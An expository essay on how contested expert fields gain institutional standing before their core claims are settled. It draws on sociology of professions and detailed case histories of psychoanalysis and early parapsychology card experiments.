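# How contested expert fields gain institutional standing before their core claims are settled

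## What institutional standing is and how it can run ahead of evidence

Institutional standing is recognition of an expert field that outlasts the individuals who work in it. It consists of academic posts, training programmes, licences, textbooks, journals, acceptance in court, official advisory roles and stable funding. People usually take these as a sign that somebody has checked the field's claims, and often somebody has. But a number of fields gained professorships, clinics or government advisory roles while their central claims were still unproved. Some of those claims later turned out to be right, some turned out to be wrong, and others are still unsettled. Seven historical cases of this, or of a failed attempt at it, are psychoanalysis, parapsychology, fingerprint and bite-mark identification, nuclear strategy, bioethics, climate science, and molecular nanotechnology together with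 cryonics. AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, is a current case. It has funders, posts and official roles, and its gravest warnings concern a catastrophe that has not happened.

A field's core claim is the one it must be right about to deserve its special authority. Suppose some engineers' core claim is that they can tell whether a bridge will fail within ten years by striking it with a hammer and listening. A city worried about its bridges founds a chair of bridge acoustics, licenses the engineers and lets them testify in lawsuits. This gives them high institutional standing, but they have almost no evidence for their claim because nobody compares their verdicts with what later happens to the bridges. In the next county, a retired inspector has listened to 400 bridges in her own time and posted her verdicts in a sealed envelope to an engineering institute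 that thought her a crank. Ten years later, the institute opens the envelope and finds that she identified 18 of the 20 bridges that failed, with only five false alarms. She has good evidence for her method but no post, pupils or textbook, and the method will probably die with her. The institute has carried out a validation study, which tests whether a method or an expert gives right answers when the testers know the right answers independently.

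A core claim is settled when informed critics from outside the field accept the evidence for it. Agreement inside the field is not enough, because training produces agreement whether or not the claim is true. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed that in healthy sciences, people who learned their field from the same models seldom disagree openly about its fundamentals (*The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, 1962).

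### Jurisdiction and boundary work

Sociologists have studied how occupations win recognition, mostly without asking whether they deserve it. Andrew Abbott uses the term jurisdiction for a profession's recognised right to decide a certain kind of question. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a 1986 article on American and English lawyers, he criticised earlier studies for focusing on how professions organise themselves and ignoring the work they control. He considered competition for work the determining fact in the history of professions.

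Abbott built this into a general model in a 1988 book, *The System of Professions*. According to a 2019 review, also titled *The system of professions*, professions compete for jurisdiction over solvable problems, and a social or technical change can weaken one profession's hold or open an area that no profession controls yet. A newcomer may take over the work, as psychotherapists took some from the clergy, or rivals may reach a settlement, as lawyers and accountants did. For Abbott, an occupation counts as a profession only if it can use abstract knowledge to expand into new areas. An unproved field can meet this test. A theory of resonance would let the bridge listeners claim dams and tower blocks as well, even if it had never worked on bridges.

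These contests take place in the workplace, in public opinion and in the law. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, applied the model to a quarrel over whether American lawyers might form joint firms with accountants, and examined each arena in turn. In July 2000, a commission of the American Bar Association recommended allowing such firms, and the association's House of Delegates voted the proposal down the same month. The state bars went on arguing, but their activity tapered off after the Enron accounting scandal of late 2001 damaged the accountants' credibility. The scandal bore on whether accountants could be trusted, but neither it nor the vote provided evidence on whether clients of joint firms got worse legal advice. As the 2019 review points out, the model can indicate where professions will fight over territory, but not who will win.

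Scientists also defend territory, partly by defining what science is. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, named this boundary work. Scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark some people or claims as outside it. He found that this helps them expand into areas that others hold, keep authority and resources from rivals they label "pseudo" or "amateur", and protect their autonomy from government.

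Gieryn's example of expansion is the physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when he argued against the clergy. When he argued against the engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to laboratories, he called it theoretical and a form of high culture that needed no practical justification. Gieryn did not think him dishonest, since science really is both, and Tyndall picked whichever description made the better case for money and posts. The campaign seems to have helped, as public spending on civil scientific research had reached £2 million by 1914, an unprecedented 3.6 per cent of civil expenditure.

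Phrenology is an example of a field that institutions excluded. It held that the brain consists of separate organs for separate mental faculties, and that a trained examiner could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Its champion in Edinburgh in the early 1800s was George Combe, whom the public regarded as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies attacked phrenology partly with evidence. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, and Combe responded by defending phrenology as an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists also had objections that had little to do with the brain. They opposed phrenology's religious ambitions and Combe's invitation to ordinary people to judge the matter for themselves. Phrenology's opponents won, and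 Combe failed to get the chair of logic at the university, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused them a section.

The anatomists were right to reject phrenology's claims about bumps on the skull. But they also had reputations and a division of academic labour to protect, and Gieryn counts these among their motives. The boundary they drew around science separated true claims from false ones only roughly. Franz Joseph Gall, who founded phrenology, had also taught that the brain is the organ of the mind, and physiological psychology later absorbed some of his ideas without accepting phrenologists into the field. Exclusion from science is therefore some evidence against a field's core claim, but how much depends on what the people who excluded it tested.

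### Scientific/intellectual movements

Abbott and Gieryn describe fights between groups that already exist. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, asked how a new group gets going in the first place. They defined a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars, and they modelled it on social movements such as those for civil rights. They offered four propositions:

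1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main intellectual tendencies of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as research money, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to local sites where members can have sustained contact with potential recruits. Laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments all serve.
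4. Its success depends on framing its ideas in ways that suit the concerns of the scholars it wants to win over.

The list deliberately leaves out whether the movement is right. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Frickel said that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. In his view, new ideas are necessary for success but do not suffice to explain it, and the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. He gave the example of the American dispute over climate change, in which he thought the deniers had seen the need to organise first and the scientists had then organised in response. The same theory explains the progress of both sides, even though they cannot both be right about the climate.

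If the four propositions are roughly correct, a field's growth is only weak evidence about its core claim. A movement with eminent founders, rich backers, good summer schools and a well-judged message would grow whether or not that claim were true. Growth is still some evidence, because good results can attract money and eminent supporters, and a movement whose predictions keep failing will presumably find it harder to recruit. But an observer who wants to know whether a field is right has to look at how its claims have fared in tests.

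*Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on the theory's methods, objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for some generalisations about helpful conditions, and that the theory contains little about how particular institutions and funders produced particular changes. Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that the theory was still under development as a recipe for changing a field.

Field-building is the deliberate effort to give a field the people, money, venues and posts it needs. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser's 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, found that most of the obvious methods of field-building have been tried and that they often work. For an academic field, these methods are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. A funder can pay for all of them before anybody knows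 whether the field's core claim is true.

### Kuhn's usual order

If Kuhn is right, the natural sciences have mostly grown differently, with institutions forming around an achievement that researchers already shared. He called such an achievement a paradigm if it was impressive enough to draw people away from competing schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Before a science has a paradigm, each writer starts again from the foundations, and the books often address rival schools as much as they address nature. Once it has one, a profession can form. Kuhn remarked that specialist journals, specialists' societies and the claim to a special place in the curriculum "have usually been associated with a group's first reception of a single paradigm".

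The historical cases often reverse that order, but they do not refute Kuhn, because he made two exceptions in the same passage. The first was for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an external social need. The second was for recent times, in which the trappings of specialisation had "acquired a prestige of their own". The first exception covers psychoanalysis, which developed within medicine, and fingerprint examination, which served the courts. Patients and judges want an answer quickly, and they will give standing to whoever offers the most plausible one. The second exception is more worrying, because it means that a field can now gain credibility from having a journal and a society, whereas it once had to establish that credibility first.

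A theory can also become a paradigm before its core claims are settled. Kuhn said that it need only seem better than its competitors, and that it never explains all the facts. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity united the field in the eighteenth century although it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

### The case for early standing and the case against

Gathering evidence takes money and years of people's careers. In the bridge example, somebody has to visit 400 bridges and wait ten years, and few people will do that without pay. If funders and universities support only what has already been shown, claims that are expensive to test stay untested, including the true ones. Tyndall's friend Thomas Henry Huxley complained in 1874 that no amount of skill in biology was sure to be "convertible into bread and cheese", and Gieryn describes the posts and research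 facilities open to British scientists of the time as paltry. In the 1930s Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation put large sums into molecular biology, a field so new that he had to name it himself. It produced little for some years.

Commitment to an unproved idea can also lead researchers to evidence they would miss if they explored without one. Some early researchers on electricity believed it was a fluid. This belief was at best half right, and according to Kuhn it could barely explain the attractions and repulsions already on record, but it led several of them to try to bottle electricity. Their attempts produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, in the 1740s. At least two investigators invented it independently, and Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found it. Franklin's success in explaining the jar then became the best argument for his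 theory.

The case against early standing is that posts and incomes give people reasons not to test their claims. Before the city licenses bridge listeners, a listener has nothing to lose by failing a validation study and a profession to gain by passing. Once she has a licence, passing leaves her about where she was and failing means losing her livelihood, so she goes from wanting the study to dreading it. Her objections can be sincere. She may think that the matter is too subtle for a crude test, or that the money would be better spent on training.

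Standing also affects who is left to raise doubts. The field trains its own successors and appoints its own examiners, and sceptics tend not to apply. Kuhn noted that when a paradigm takes hold, the people who cling to older views "are simply read out of the profession", which from then on ignores their work. This does little harm if the paradigm is a good one. But a field that can exclude dissenters before it has a successful paradigm may lose the people who would have found its mistakes.

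Outside critics have careers too, and may go on refusing good evidence because accepting it would mean giving up professional territory. Combe protested that the experts could not judge phrenology fairly because most of them had already declared their contempt for it. He was wrong about phrenology, but his complaint was reasonable, and it exposes a difficulty in the definition of "settled". The remedy is to ask what the critics say would change their minds, and whether anyone has done it.

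The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of standing. A research grant or a fixed-term post pays people to find out whether a claim is true. Granting them a licence, or the right to testify as experts, assumes that it is. That evidence is expensive to gather is a good reason to give the city's listeners a laboratory, but not to let them condemn bridges. In practice, the two kinds of standing are hard to keep separate. Judges will call a professor of bridge acoustics, and a government that needs advice will ask whoever has a title. Sometimes the decision also cannot wait for the evidence, and the choice is between an untested expert and no expert.

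### How the cases were chosen

The seven historical cases are included because they ended differently and because enough evidence survives to tell what people knew at the time. They are not a random sample of contested fields. Historians write about famous failures, which make good cautionary tales, and about famous successes, whose successors hold professorships and celebrate anniversaries. Weaver's gamble on molecular biology is well known because it succeeded. Hardly anyone would have heard of a field that held three conferences in the 1950s, tested its idea, rejected it and disbanded, even though it would be an excellent example of institutions helping people to learn.

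Earlier work has the same problem. Open Philanthropy chose its cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as the foundation saw it in 2016, and partly because good sources were available. Frickel and Gross did better in one respect by deliberately including movements that failed. But Frickel conceded to Muehlhauser that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and wanted explicitly comparative research instead.

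These seven cases therefore can't establish that, say, three in seven contested fields turn out to be right. They can show that an outcome is possible, and one good counterexample is enough to disprove a rule such as "early standing always corrupts a field". They can also show in detail who granted the standing and what those people could have checked at the time. Estimating how often fields correct themselves requires statistical studies of many fields.

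## Psychoanalysis: training institutes, clinics and the capture of American psychiatry

Psychoanalysis is both a theory of the mind and a treatment for mental disorders. The Viennese physician Sigmund Freud began to develop it in the 1890s. Its core claims are that neuroses (an old name for conditions such as hysteria, phobias and compulsions) come from unconscious mental conflicts, and that analysis cures patients by uncovering those conflicts. By 1960 nearly every American medical school taught methods derived from psychoanalysis, but the evidence for both claims still consisted mostly of reports on individual patients.

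### Freud's case reports

In December 1908 G. Stanley Hall, one of the most influential psychologists in the United States, invited Freud to lecture at Clark University in Massachusetts (Fancher, 1998, *Introduction to "The Origin and Development of Psychoanalysis"*). Freud gave five lectures there in 1909. The first, published in *The Origin and Development of Psychoanalysis* (Freud, 1910), focused on a patient of his colleague Josef Breuer, a woman of 21 with a paralysed arm and leg, disturbed vision and, for several weeks of a hot summer, an inability to drink. Under hypnosis she recalled her disgust at seeing her governess's dog drink from a glass, which she had been too polite to mention. She then asked for water, drank a large quantity, and never had the symptom again.

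Breuer traced almost all her other symptoms to similar scenes, and Freud said that his own patients fitted the pattern. One was a woman of about forty who made a smacking noise whenever she was agitated. He traced it to two occasions when she had tried hard to keep quiet, once beside a sick child who had just fallen asleep and once behind frightened horses. He concluded that such patients "suffer from reminiscences". They had suppressed a strong emotion, which then found an outlet in the body, and remembering the scene cured them only if they felt the emotion again.

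Breuer's patient may have recovered in this way, but her case is weak evidence that others do. Freud told the audience that doctors expected hysteria to clear up on its own eventually, so some patients would have improved whatever Breuer did. To know whether remembering helped, one would need to count the patients who remembered and stayed ill, and those who recovered without remembering. The requirement that patients remember with emotion made even the failures hard to interpret, because an analyst could always suppose that a patient who stayed ill had not felt enough while remembering.

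The lectures nevertheless won powerful American advocates, including James Jackson Putnam of Harvard (Daria Colombo and Robert Michels, *Psychoanalysis and Psychiatry in America*, Psychiatric News, 2019). Early analyses aimed at particular symptoms and took a year or less, but by about 1920 analysis was becoming an open-ended exploration of the patient's character that lasted years. This made it harder to tell when treatment had failed.

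### The Berlin Polyclinic and the training analysis

Berlin's analysts opened the first psychoanalytic clinic on 14 February 1920. Its standing came from inside the movement, since Max Eitingon, a loyal follower of Freud, owned the clinic and was its patron. Lockot's encyclopedia entry *Berliner Psychoanalytische Poliklinik* describes it as the model for combining treatment, research and training in one unit. In eight and a half years, 1,600 people asked for treatment and 640 received it. About two thirds of the patients were poor and paid nothing. Treatment took about 200 hours on average, and the staff rejected shorter therapies as "failures" despite a long waiting list.

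In 1925 Eitingon proposed rules requiring candidates to take courses in theory, undergo a personal analysis, and treat patients under supervision. Institutes elsewhere copied these rules. A century after the clinic opened, the German Psychoanalytic Society still treated this "Eitingon model" as a point of reference in its conference report, *Bericht zur Tagung „100 Years of Psychoanalytic Training (1920-2020)“*.

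There were decent reasons for analysts to undergo a personal analysis. Freud recommended it in 1912, crediting the idea to Carl Jung's group in Zurich. An analyst who is blind to his own motives may well misread a patient's. *Training Analysis*, a history of the practice, also points out that nobody had published a description of the technique until 1912, so undergoing analysis was the most practical way to learn it (Innamorati and Sarracino, 2012).

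But requiring candidates to undergo a training analysis also made the theory hard to criticise, even from inside. If a candidate told his training analyst that an interpretation of his dream was far-fetched, the analyst could treat the objection as a symptom as well as an argument, and he also had a say in the candidate's career. The British analyst Edward Glover complained that candidates' objections "rate as 'resistances'", meaning defences against an unwelcome truth, and that the arrangement tends to perpetuate error. Hanns Sachs, one of the first full-time training analysts, compared the training analysis to a monk's novitiate.

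In 1911 Jung, reviewing an essay by the American Morton Prince, wrote that understanding psychoanalysis "is a function of analytical self-knowledge". By this standard, people who have not examined themselves by the analytic method cannot properly judge it. Those who have done so usually chose the method, paid for it and learned it from a believer. Jung's rule therefore disqualified most of the outside critics whose agreement could have settled the theory's claims.

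Freud wrote in 1937 that, for practical reasons, a candidate's personal analysis could only be short and incomplete, but after his death the institutes kept lengthening it until it took hundreds of hours. Innamorati and Sarracino found no serious attempt to study whether it makes anyone a better analyst. Its supporters say one of its purposes is to strengthen the candidate's conviction that psychoanalysis works. Several prominent analysts, including Freud's daughter Anna, expressed doubts about the system, but the institutes mostly carried on as before.

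### How analysts came to lead American psychiatry

The American Psychoanalytic Association, founded in 1911, admitted only physicians until 1989. According to Agrawal (2024), in *It's time for physicians to return to psychoanalysis*, its members believed that Americans would accept psychoanalysis only as a treatment for a medical disorder. Freud disagreed with the restriction. He had assured his audience at Clark University that they needed no medical education to follow him, and the Berlin institute trained non-doctors, as Tardits notes in *The Berlin Model*. He gave in when A. A. Brill, his American translator, threatened to withdraw all the Americans from the international association.

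The rule worked well as a way to win jurisdiction. In 1954 the national associations of psychiatrists, physicians and psychoanalysts jointly declared that psychotherapy was a medical procedure that only physicians, or people they supervised, should carry out. Neither the rule nor the declaration depended on evidence that physicians make better analysts. Psychologists had to sue in the 1980s to gain entry to the institutes.

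The Second World War gave the analysts a much larger public. Harrington (2023), in *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution*, describes American psychiatry before the war as a patchwork. Biologically minded psychiatrists worked mostly in state hospitals, using shock treatments and lobotomies. Others treated troubled but not severely ill people in clinics, and many of these psychiatrists had adopted Freud's ideas by the 1930s. The army's many traumatised soldiers resembled the clinic patients far more than the hospital ones. Psychiatrists who gave them quick psychotherapy reported that mute men spoke and paralysed men moved. The psychiatrists acknowledged among themselves that they had fallen short in many ways, but the public thought they had succeeded. Nobody could tell from such reports how many of the men would have recovered with rest and regular meals.

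After the war William Menninger, formerly the chief psychiatric consultant to the army's surgeon general, led a group that wanted psychiatry to tackle poverty, crime, prejudice and the appeal of dictators. In 1948 President Truman sent the American Psychiatric Association a greeting that called for "experts in human engineering". Harrington thinks Menninger probably wrote it. In 1946 Truman had signed the law that led to the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the first federal agency for psychiatry. Its first director, Robert Felix, came from public health and was most interested in the social and psychological causes of mental illness. In 1952 he put a psychoanalyst in charge of the institute's own research.

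Analysts who had fled Europe helped bring psychoanalysis into academic medicine, and by the 1950s analysts held many of the major chairs of psychiatry. In 1960, 95 per cent of medical schools reported teaching psychoanalytic and psychodynamic methods ("psychodynamic" covers analysis and the looser therapies derived from it). Almost every head of department said this approach dominated the field. These reports do not show how many psychiatrists believed all of what was taught.

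By then the government, the army and the medical schools had all granted psychoanalysis standing, and each could cite the others' recognition. None of them had asked for a controlled comparison, but such trials were still fairly new in medicine. The alternatives in 1946 included lobotomy, which damaged the frontal lobes as analysis did not. Electroshock was another, and Menninger's group used its first report to warn against its "promiscuous and indiscriminate use".

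### Eysenck's figures

The psychologist Hans Eysenck tried to supply a comparison while psychoanalysts were still gaining influence. In *The Effects of Psychotherapy* (Eysenck, 1952), he collected 19 studies of neurotic patients, covering more than 7,000 cases. Some of his data on psychoanalysis came from reports that the institutes in Berlin, London and Chicago had published on their own patients.

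They had not kept a control group, so Eysenck used two from elsewhere. One consisted of neurotic patients in New York state hospitals, who got custodial care and little or no psychotherapy. The other consisted of 500 people who had claimed disability insurance benefits for a neurosis and whose family doctors had treated them with sedatives, tonics and reassurance. In each group 72 per cent recovered or improved, the insurance claimants within two years. By comparison, 44 per cent of patients in psychoanalysis improved, as did 64 per cent of those in mixed kinds of psychotherapy.

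These figures are too weak to support their apparent implication that analysis does harm. Eysenck counted as failures the roughly one-third of patients who broke off analysis. Among those who finished, about 66 per cent improved. Nobody had assigned patients to the groups at random, and he admitted that the state hospitals probably had more lenient standards of improvement than the analysts. He also had a stake in the result because he was arguing against training clinical psychologists in psychotherapy. He concluded only that the data failed to show that psychotherapy helped, and that settling the matter would require properly planned experiments.

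That much was correct, and it should have worried a field that had run clinics for thirty years. The main answer came in 1977, when Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass pooled controlled studies and found that the average psychotherapy patient ended up better off than 75 per cent of the controls. National Elf Service's *Psychotherapy for adult depression*, which tells this story, adds that 2018 work by Pim Cuijpers and others found the benefits less clear-cut. Smith and Glass were defending psychotherapy as a whole, however, so their result helped the rivals of psychoanalysis as much as the analysts.

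### What a cure would prove

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that collecting more data could not support Freud's theory, because the theory could explain whatever people did. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, the turning of an impulse to a higher purpose.

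The best reply came from another critic, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who pointed out that some of Freud's claims are testable. Freud held, for example, that repressed homosexual desire causes paranoia. If that is true, paranoia should become rarer as societies stop punishing homosexuality, and researchers can check whether it does. On this view, the fault lay with analysts who did not look for such tests.

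Grünbaum's own objection, in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), was that a successful treatment does not by itself prove an interpretation true. The patient may have got better because an impressive doctor offered it with confidence. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* calls this the classic charge against Freudian theory: cures do not support the theory if something other than insight into repressed wishes can explain them.

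Grünbaum thought that Freud had seen the difficulty and had tried to meet it with an argument from two premises:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
2. Only such correct insight can cure a neurosis.

If both premises were true, every lasting cure would show that the analyst's interpretations had matched, or "tallied" with, something real in the patient. But if neurotic patients also recover with other treatments, or with none, the second premise is false and the argument fails. Without that argument, analysts cannot rule out that their patients are repeating what the analysts themselves suggested.

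Freud's defenders answered that Grünbaum had based this argument on a couple of passages, and that Freud never regarded cures as his only evidence but also counted dreams, slips of the tongue and what patients say when they let their thoughts wander. They may well be right about Freud, but their answer does less to remove the worry about suggestion, since patients have usually worked out the views of the analyst who hears their dreams. According to the Psychiatric News article, many analysts now think that Freud's great contribution was a useful clinical method, and they no longer aim to collect data that might confirm his theory. This is a respectable position for a therapist, but it gives up much of what analysts claimed to know when they acquired their academic chairs.

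### How the analysts lost psychiatry

Eysenck's article appeared eight years before psychoanalysis reached 95 per cent of medical schools, so it evidently did not stop the rise. The fall came in the 1970s and, in Harrington's account, began with a failed policy. The psychiatrists who led the field wanted to move severely ill people out of state hospitals and into community care, and a 1963 law paid for new local centres. The states emptied the hospitals much faster than anyone built or staffed the centres. The number of patients in public mental hospitals fell from about 560,000 in 1955 to 160,000 in 1977, and many former patients ended up in dreary boarding houses, in jail or on the street.

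Other groups had separate grievances. Gay, lesbian and bisexual activists picketed meetings of the American Psychiatric Association because psychiatry classed homosexuality as a disease, and feminists accused analysts of covering up the sexual abuse of children. During the mid-1970s recession, health insurers asked why they should pay clinicians who did not seem to practise medicine. Psychoanalysis had gained its place in medicine through the physicians-only rule, and insurers now held it to medical standards.

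The angriest critics were probably the families of people with schizophrenia. Analysts had told them, especially the mothers, that they had caused the illness, and many were looking after adult children whom hospitals had discharged. In 1979 the families began to organise as the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill, and they lobbied for brain research. Herbert Pardes, the new director of the NIMH, became an ally.

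In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-III. The first edition, from 1952, had been full of psychodynamic ideas. The third defined most disorders by lists of symptoms and took no position on their causes. According to *How “mood‐incongruent psychosis” was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III* (Takiue, 2025), the main purpose of this neutrality was to get rid of psychoanalytic theory. Psychiatrists could now make a diagnosis without the theory of unconscious conflict, and nobody had to refute it first.

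Historians disagree about the role evidence played in the decline of psychoanalysis. Harrington blames complacency and overreach. Yeung (2021), in *Is the Influence of Freud Declining in Psychology and Psychiatry?*, follows other writers in attributing the decline to a lack of empirical support. The two explanations are compatible. Few of the people who ended the analysts' dominance were testing whether unconscious conflict causes neurosis, but good trials would have given the analysts evidence to show insurers.

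Yeung also found that the share of psychiatry papers citing Freud fell from between 4 and 4.5 per cent in the late 1950s to just under 0.5 per cent in the 2010s. Part of the fall may be because his ideas became too familiar to need a citation. In the psychoanalytic literature, the share citing him rose from between 10 and 20 per cent before the 1980s to between 25 and 30 per cent since 2000.

### Did biological psychiatry have better evidence?

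Harrington argues that brain science had not refuted Freud, and that biological psychiatrists took over without any new breakthrough in science or treatment. The drugs they praised in the 1980s dated from the 1950s, when analysts ran the field. The important discoveries about how those drugs change brain chemistry were also a generation old. The biologists argued mainly from common sense that psychiatry is a branch of medicine and should operate like one.

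She seems to be right about the timing, and the sociologist Whooley came to a similar view by a different route, reading through the *American Journal of Psychiatry* and its predecessors. Whooley concluded that American psychiatry has reinvented itself five times in 200 years, each time based on promises. In *Not doomed*, a response to Whooley, the British psychiatrist Ikkos (2023) finds the account too harsh on community psychiatry but expects the core of the argument to stand.

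Still, biological psychiatry had evidence even without a new breakthrough, and Harrington's own history counts against her stronger statements. In 1956, under pressure from Congress, the NIMH set up a centre to work out how to test psychiatric drugs. Its staff showed that chlorpromazine and similar drugs worked better than placebos, and largely invented the methods for such trials. By 1980, biological psychiatry, unlike psychoanalysis, had treatments that had passed controlled tests. It still lacked proof of its larger claim that researchers would soon find the biological causes of mental illness and cure patients by treating them.

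That claim has held up poorly so far. Brain scans produced many findings, but these were hard to replicate and hardly changed how doctors diagnosed or treated most patients. In the late 1980s researchers reported linking a gene region to manic depression in an Amish community, but this was a false lead. Harrington writes that newer drugs had milder immediate side effects but generally worked no better than the old ones. Clozapine is an exception, because it helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. Thomas Insel, who directed the NIMH for 13 years, announced in 2013 that the institute would stop basing its research on the DSM. After he left in 2015, he said he had spent about $20 billion without having "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery.

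Insel was setting a high standard, because suicide rates also depend on jobs, housing and access to treatment, and so can rise while treatments improve. His confession is good evidence that the research did not help patients on the scale its supporters had promised, but it provides little evidence about whether mental illness has biological causes.

The new leaders had their own financial reasons not to examine their drugs too closely. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2008 annual meeting, 273 speakers disclosed 888 consulting contracts with drug companies and another 483 contracts to serve on the companies' speakers' bureaus. The counts do not show how much money changed hands or whether it altered anyone's conclusions, but a profession with these ties is unlikely to be the first to notice that its drugs have stopped improving.

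### Recent trials of psychodynamic therapy

Psychodynamic therapists began to run trials after losing most of their power. *The Efficacy of Experiential Dynamic Therapies* (Lilliengren, Mechler and colleagues, 2025) pooled 57 randomised trials with 4,330 patients, the oldest from 1978. The therapies are short, about 15 sessions on average, and the therapist helps patients notice how they avoid painful feelings and then experience them. The review reports results as differences between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

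| Comparison | Advantage at end of therapy | Advantage at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| All inactive controls | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| All active treatments | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy only | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) |

The large effects partly reflect weak comparison groups. Most of the inactive controls were people on a waiting list or without any treatment, and against them the advantage was 1.27. Adding the therapy to medication gave an advantage of 0.27 over medication alone, which was not significant. Better trials also tended to find smaller effects against inactive controls. The advantage over active treatments at follow-up is more interesting, but it came mainly from comparisons with supportive therapy and other psychotherapies. There was no clear difference between the therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works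 on patients' present thoughts and habits. The reviewers had taken part in some of the trials, though none rated the quality of their own.

Reviews and trials from 2026 mostly report similar results for psychodynamic therapy and CBT. *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports a 12-week trial for generalised anxiety in which scores fell by more than half under both therapies and hardly changed among patients on the waiting list. A failure to find a difference can mean that a trial was too small. *Psychodynamic treatments taking an embodied perspective and their effect on depressive symptomatology* goes further by testing for equivalence. In four trials with 592 patients, body-focused psychodynamic treatments and CBT differed by 0.08, and the data ruled out a difference large enough to matter to patients.

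Long-term therapy is closer to what Freud's followers practised. Moser, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Long‐Term Psychodynamic Psychotherapy for Depression*, found 16 trials of therapies that lasted at least nine months. The advantage over other structured treatments was 0.17 and not significant, but it rose to 0.28 and became significant when they removed one outlying trial with an unfavourable result. They consider the evidence good enough for a strong recommendation, although they judged none of the 16 trials to be at low risk of bias overall. One of the reviewers, Peter Fonagy, had worked on at least three of the trials. Only one trial tested traditional psychoanalysis, and it was published in 2019, almost sixty years after 95 per cent of medical schools were teaching the approach.

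Psychodynamic therapy helps many patients, probably about as much as its main rivals do, but that doesn't show that the theory behind it is true. Suppose a village healer gives willow bark for fevers because willows grow in damp places, where fevers are common, and he believes that cures grow near their causes. Willow bark contains a relative of aspirin, so his patients feel better even though his theory is wrong. A trial comparing the bark with no treatment would show that it helps, but not that cures grow near their causes.

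The trials undermine one part of Freud's theory as Grünbaum reconstructed it, the claim that insight into unconscious conflicts is necessary for a cure. CBT does not set out to uncover such conflicts, and its patients do about as well. Unconscious conflict might still cause some neuroses, and insight might be one of several things that help. Lilliengren and colleagues cite studies in which patients who felt more emotion in their sessions improved more, which fits Freud's remark at Clark that remembering without emotion does nothing. But patients who are already recovering may find it easier to feel emotion. A direct test of whether insight helps would have to give two groups the same therapy, with interpretations of unconscious conflict in only one.

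This research gives the least support to the personal analysis of candidates. Innamorati and Sarracino cite findings that more frequent sessions improve the results of therapy only up to about two a week. When they wrote in 2012, some institutes still required candidates to attend five sessions a week.

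## Parapsychology: university laboratories and strict methods without an agreed effect

Parapsychology is the experimental study of supposed psychic abilities, or "psi". Its core claim is that people can receive information without using any known sense, whether from another mind (telepathy), a hidden object (clairvoyance) or the future (precognition). Parapsychologists have run controlled experiments for about a century but have gained far less institutional standing than psychoanalysts, who took over American psychiatry with hardly any such experiments.

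Parapsychologists had good reason to choose experiments. Many earlier investigators had studied mediums, some of whom cheated. In the New York Review of Books, one researcher recalled a Harvard group that worked out how a famous Boston medium did her tricks in the 1920s. The publicity brought her new followers. Experiments that count correct guesses don't need a medium, and any university can repeat them.

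### Rhine's cards

Joseph Banks Rhine, who had trained as a botanist, founded the best-known laboratory at Duke University in North Carolina and made it famous with a 1934 book, *Extrasensory Perception*. His subjects guessed cards from a pack of 25 designed by his colleague Karl Zener, with five cards for each of five symbols: a circle, a plus sign, three wavy lines, a square and a star. In the basic test, the experimenter picked up each card in turn and wrote down the subject's guess.

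Someone with no special ability has a one-in-five chance of guessing each card correctly, so they average 5 hits per 25-card pack. If the guesses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores usually stray from the average, is √(25 × 1/5 × 4/5) = 2. A score of 7 on one pack is therefore not unusual. But the standard deviation of an average over *n* packs is 2/√*n*, so an average of 7 becomes harder to attribute to chance as the number of packs grows.

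| Packs guessed | Standard deviation of the average | Probability of averaging 7 or more by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1 or 2 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.2 | less than 1 in a billion billion |

When a subject averages 7 over 100 packs, the arithmetic rules out only luck as the explanation. A subject who glimpses two or three cards per pack, perhaps reflected in the experimenter's glasses, and guesses the rest will also average about 7. Critics pointed to such sensory cues, to careless shuffling that made the order easier to predict, and to recording errors by experimenters who hoped for hits. Selective reporting can produce high-scoring subjects without any of these flaws. If a thousand students try ten packs each, one or two should average 7 or more by luck, and a laboratory that reports only their scores will seem to have found psychics.

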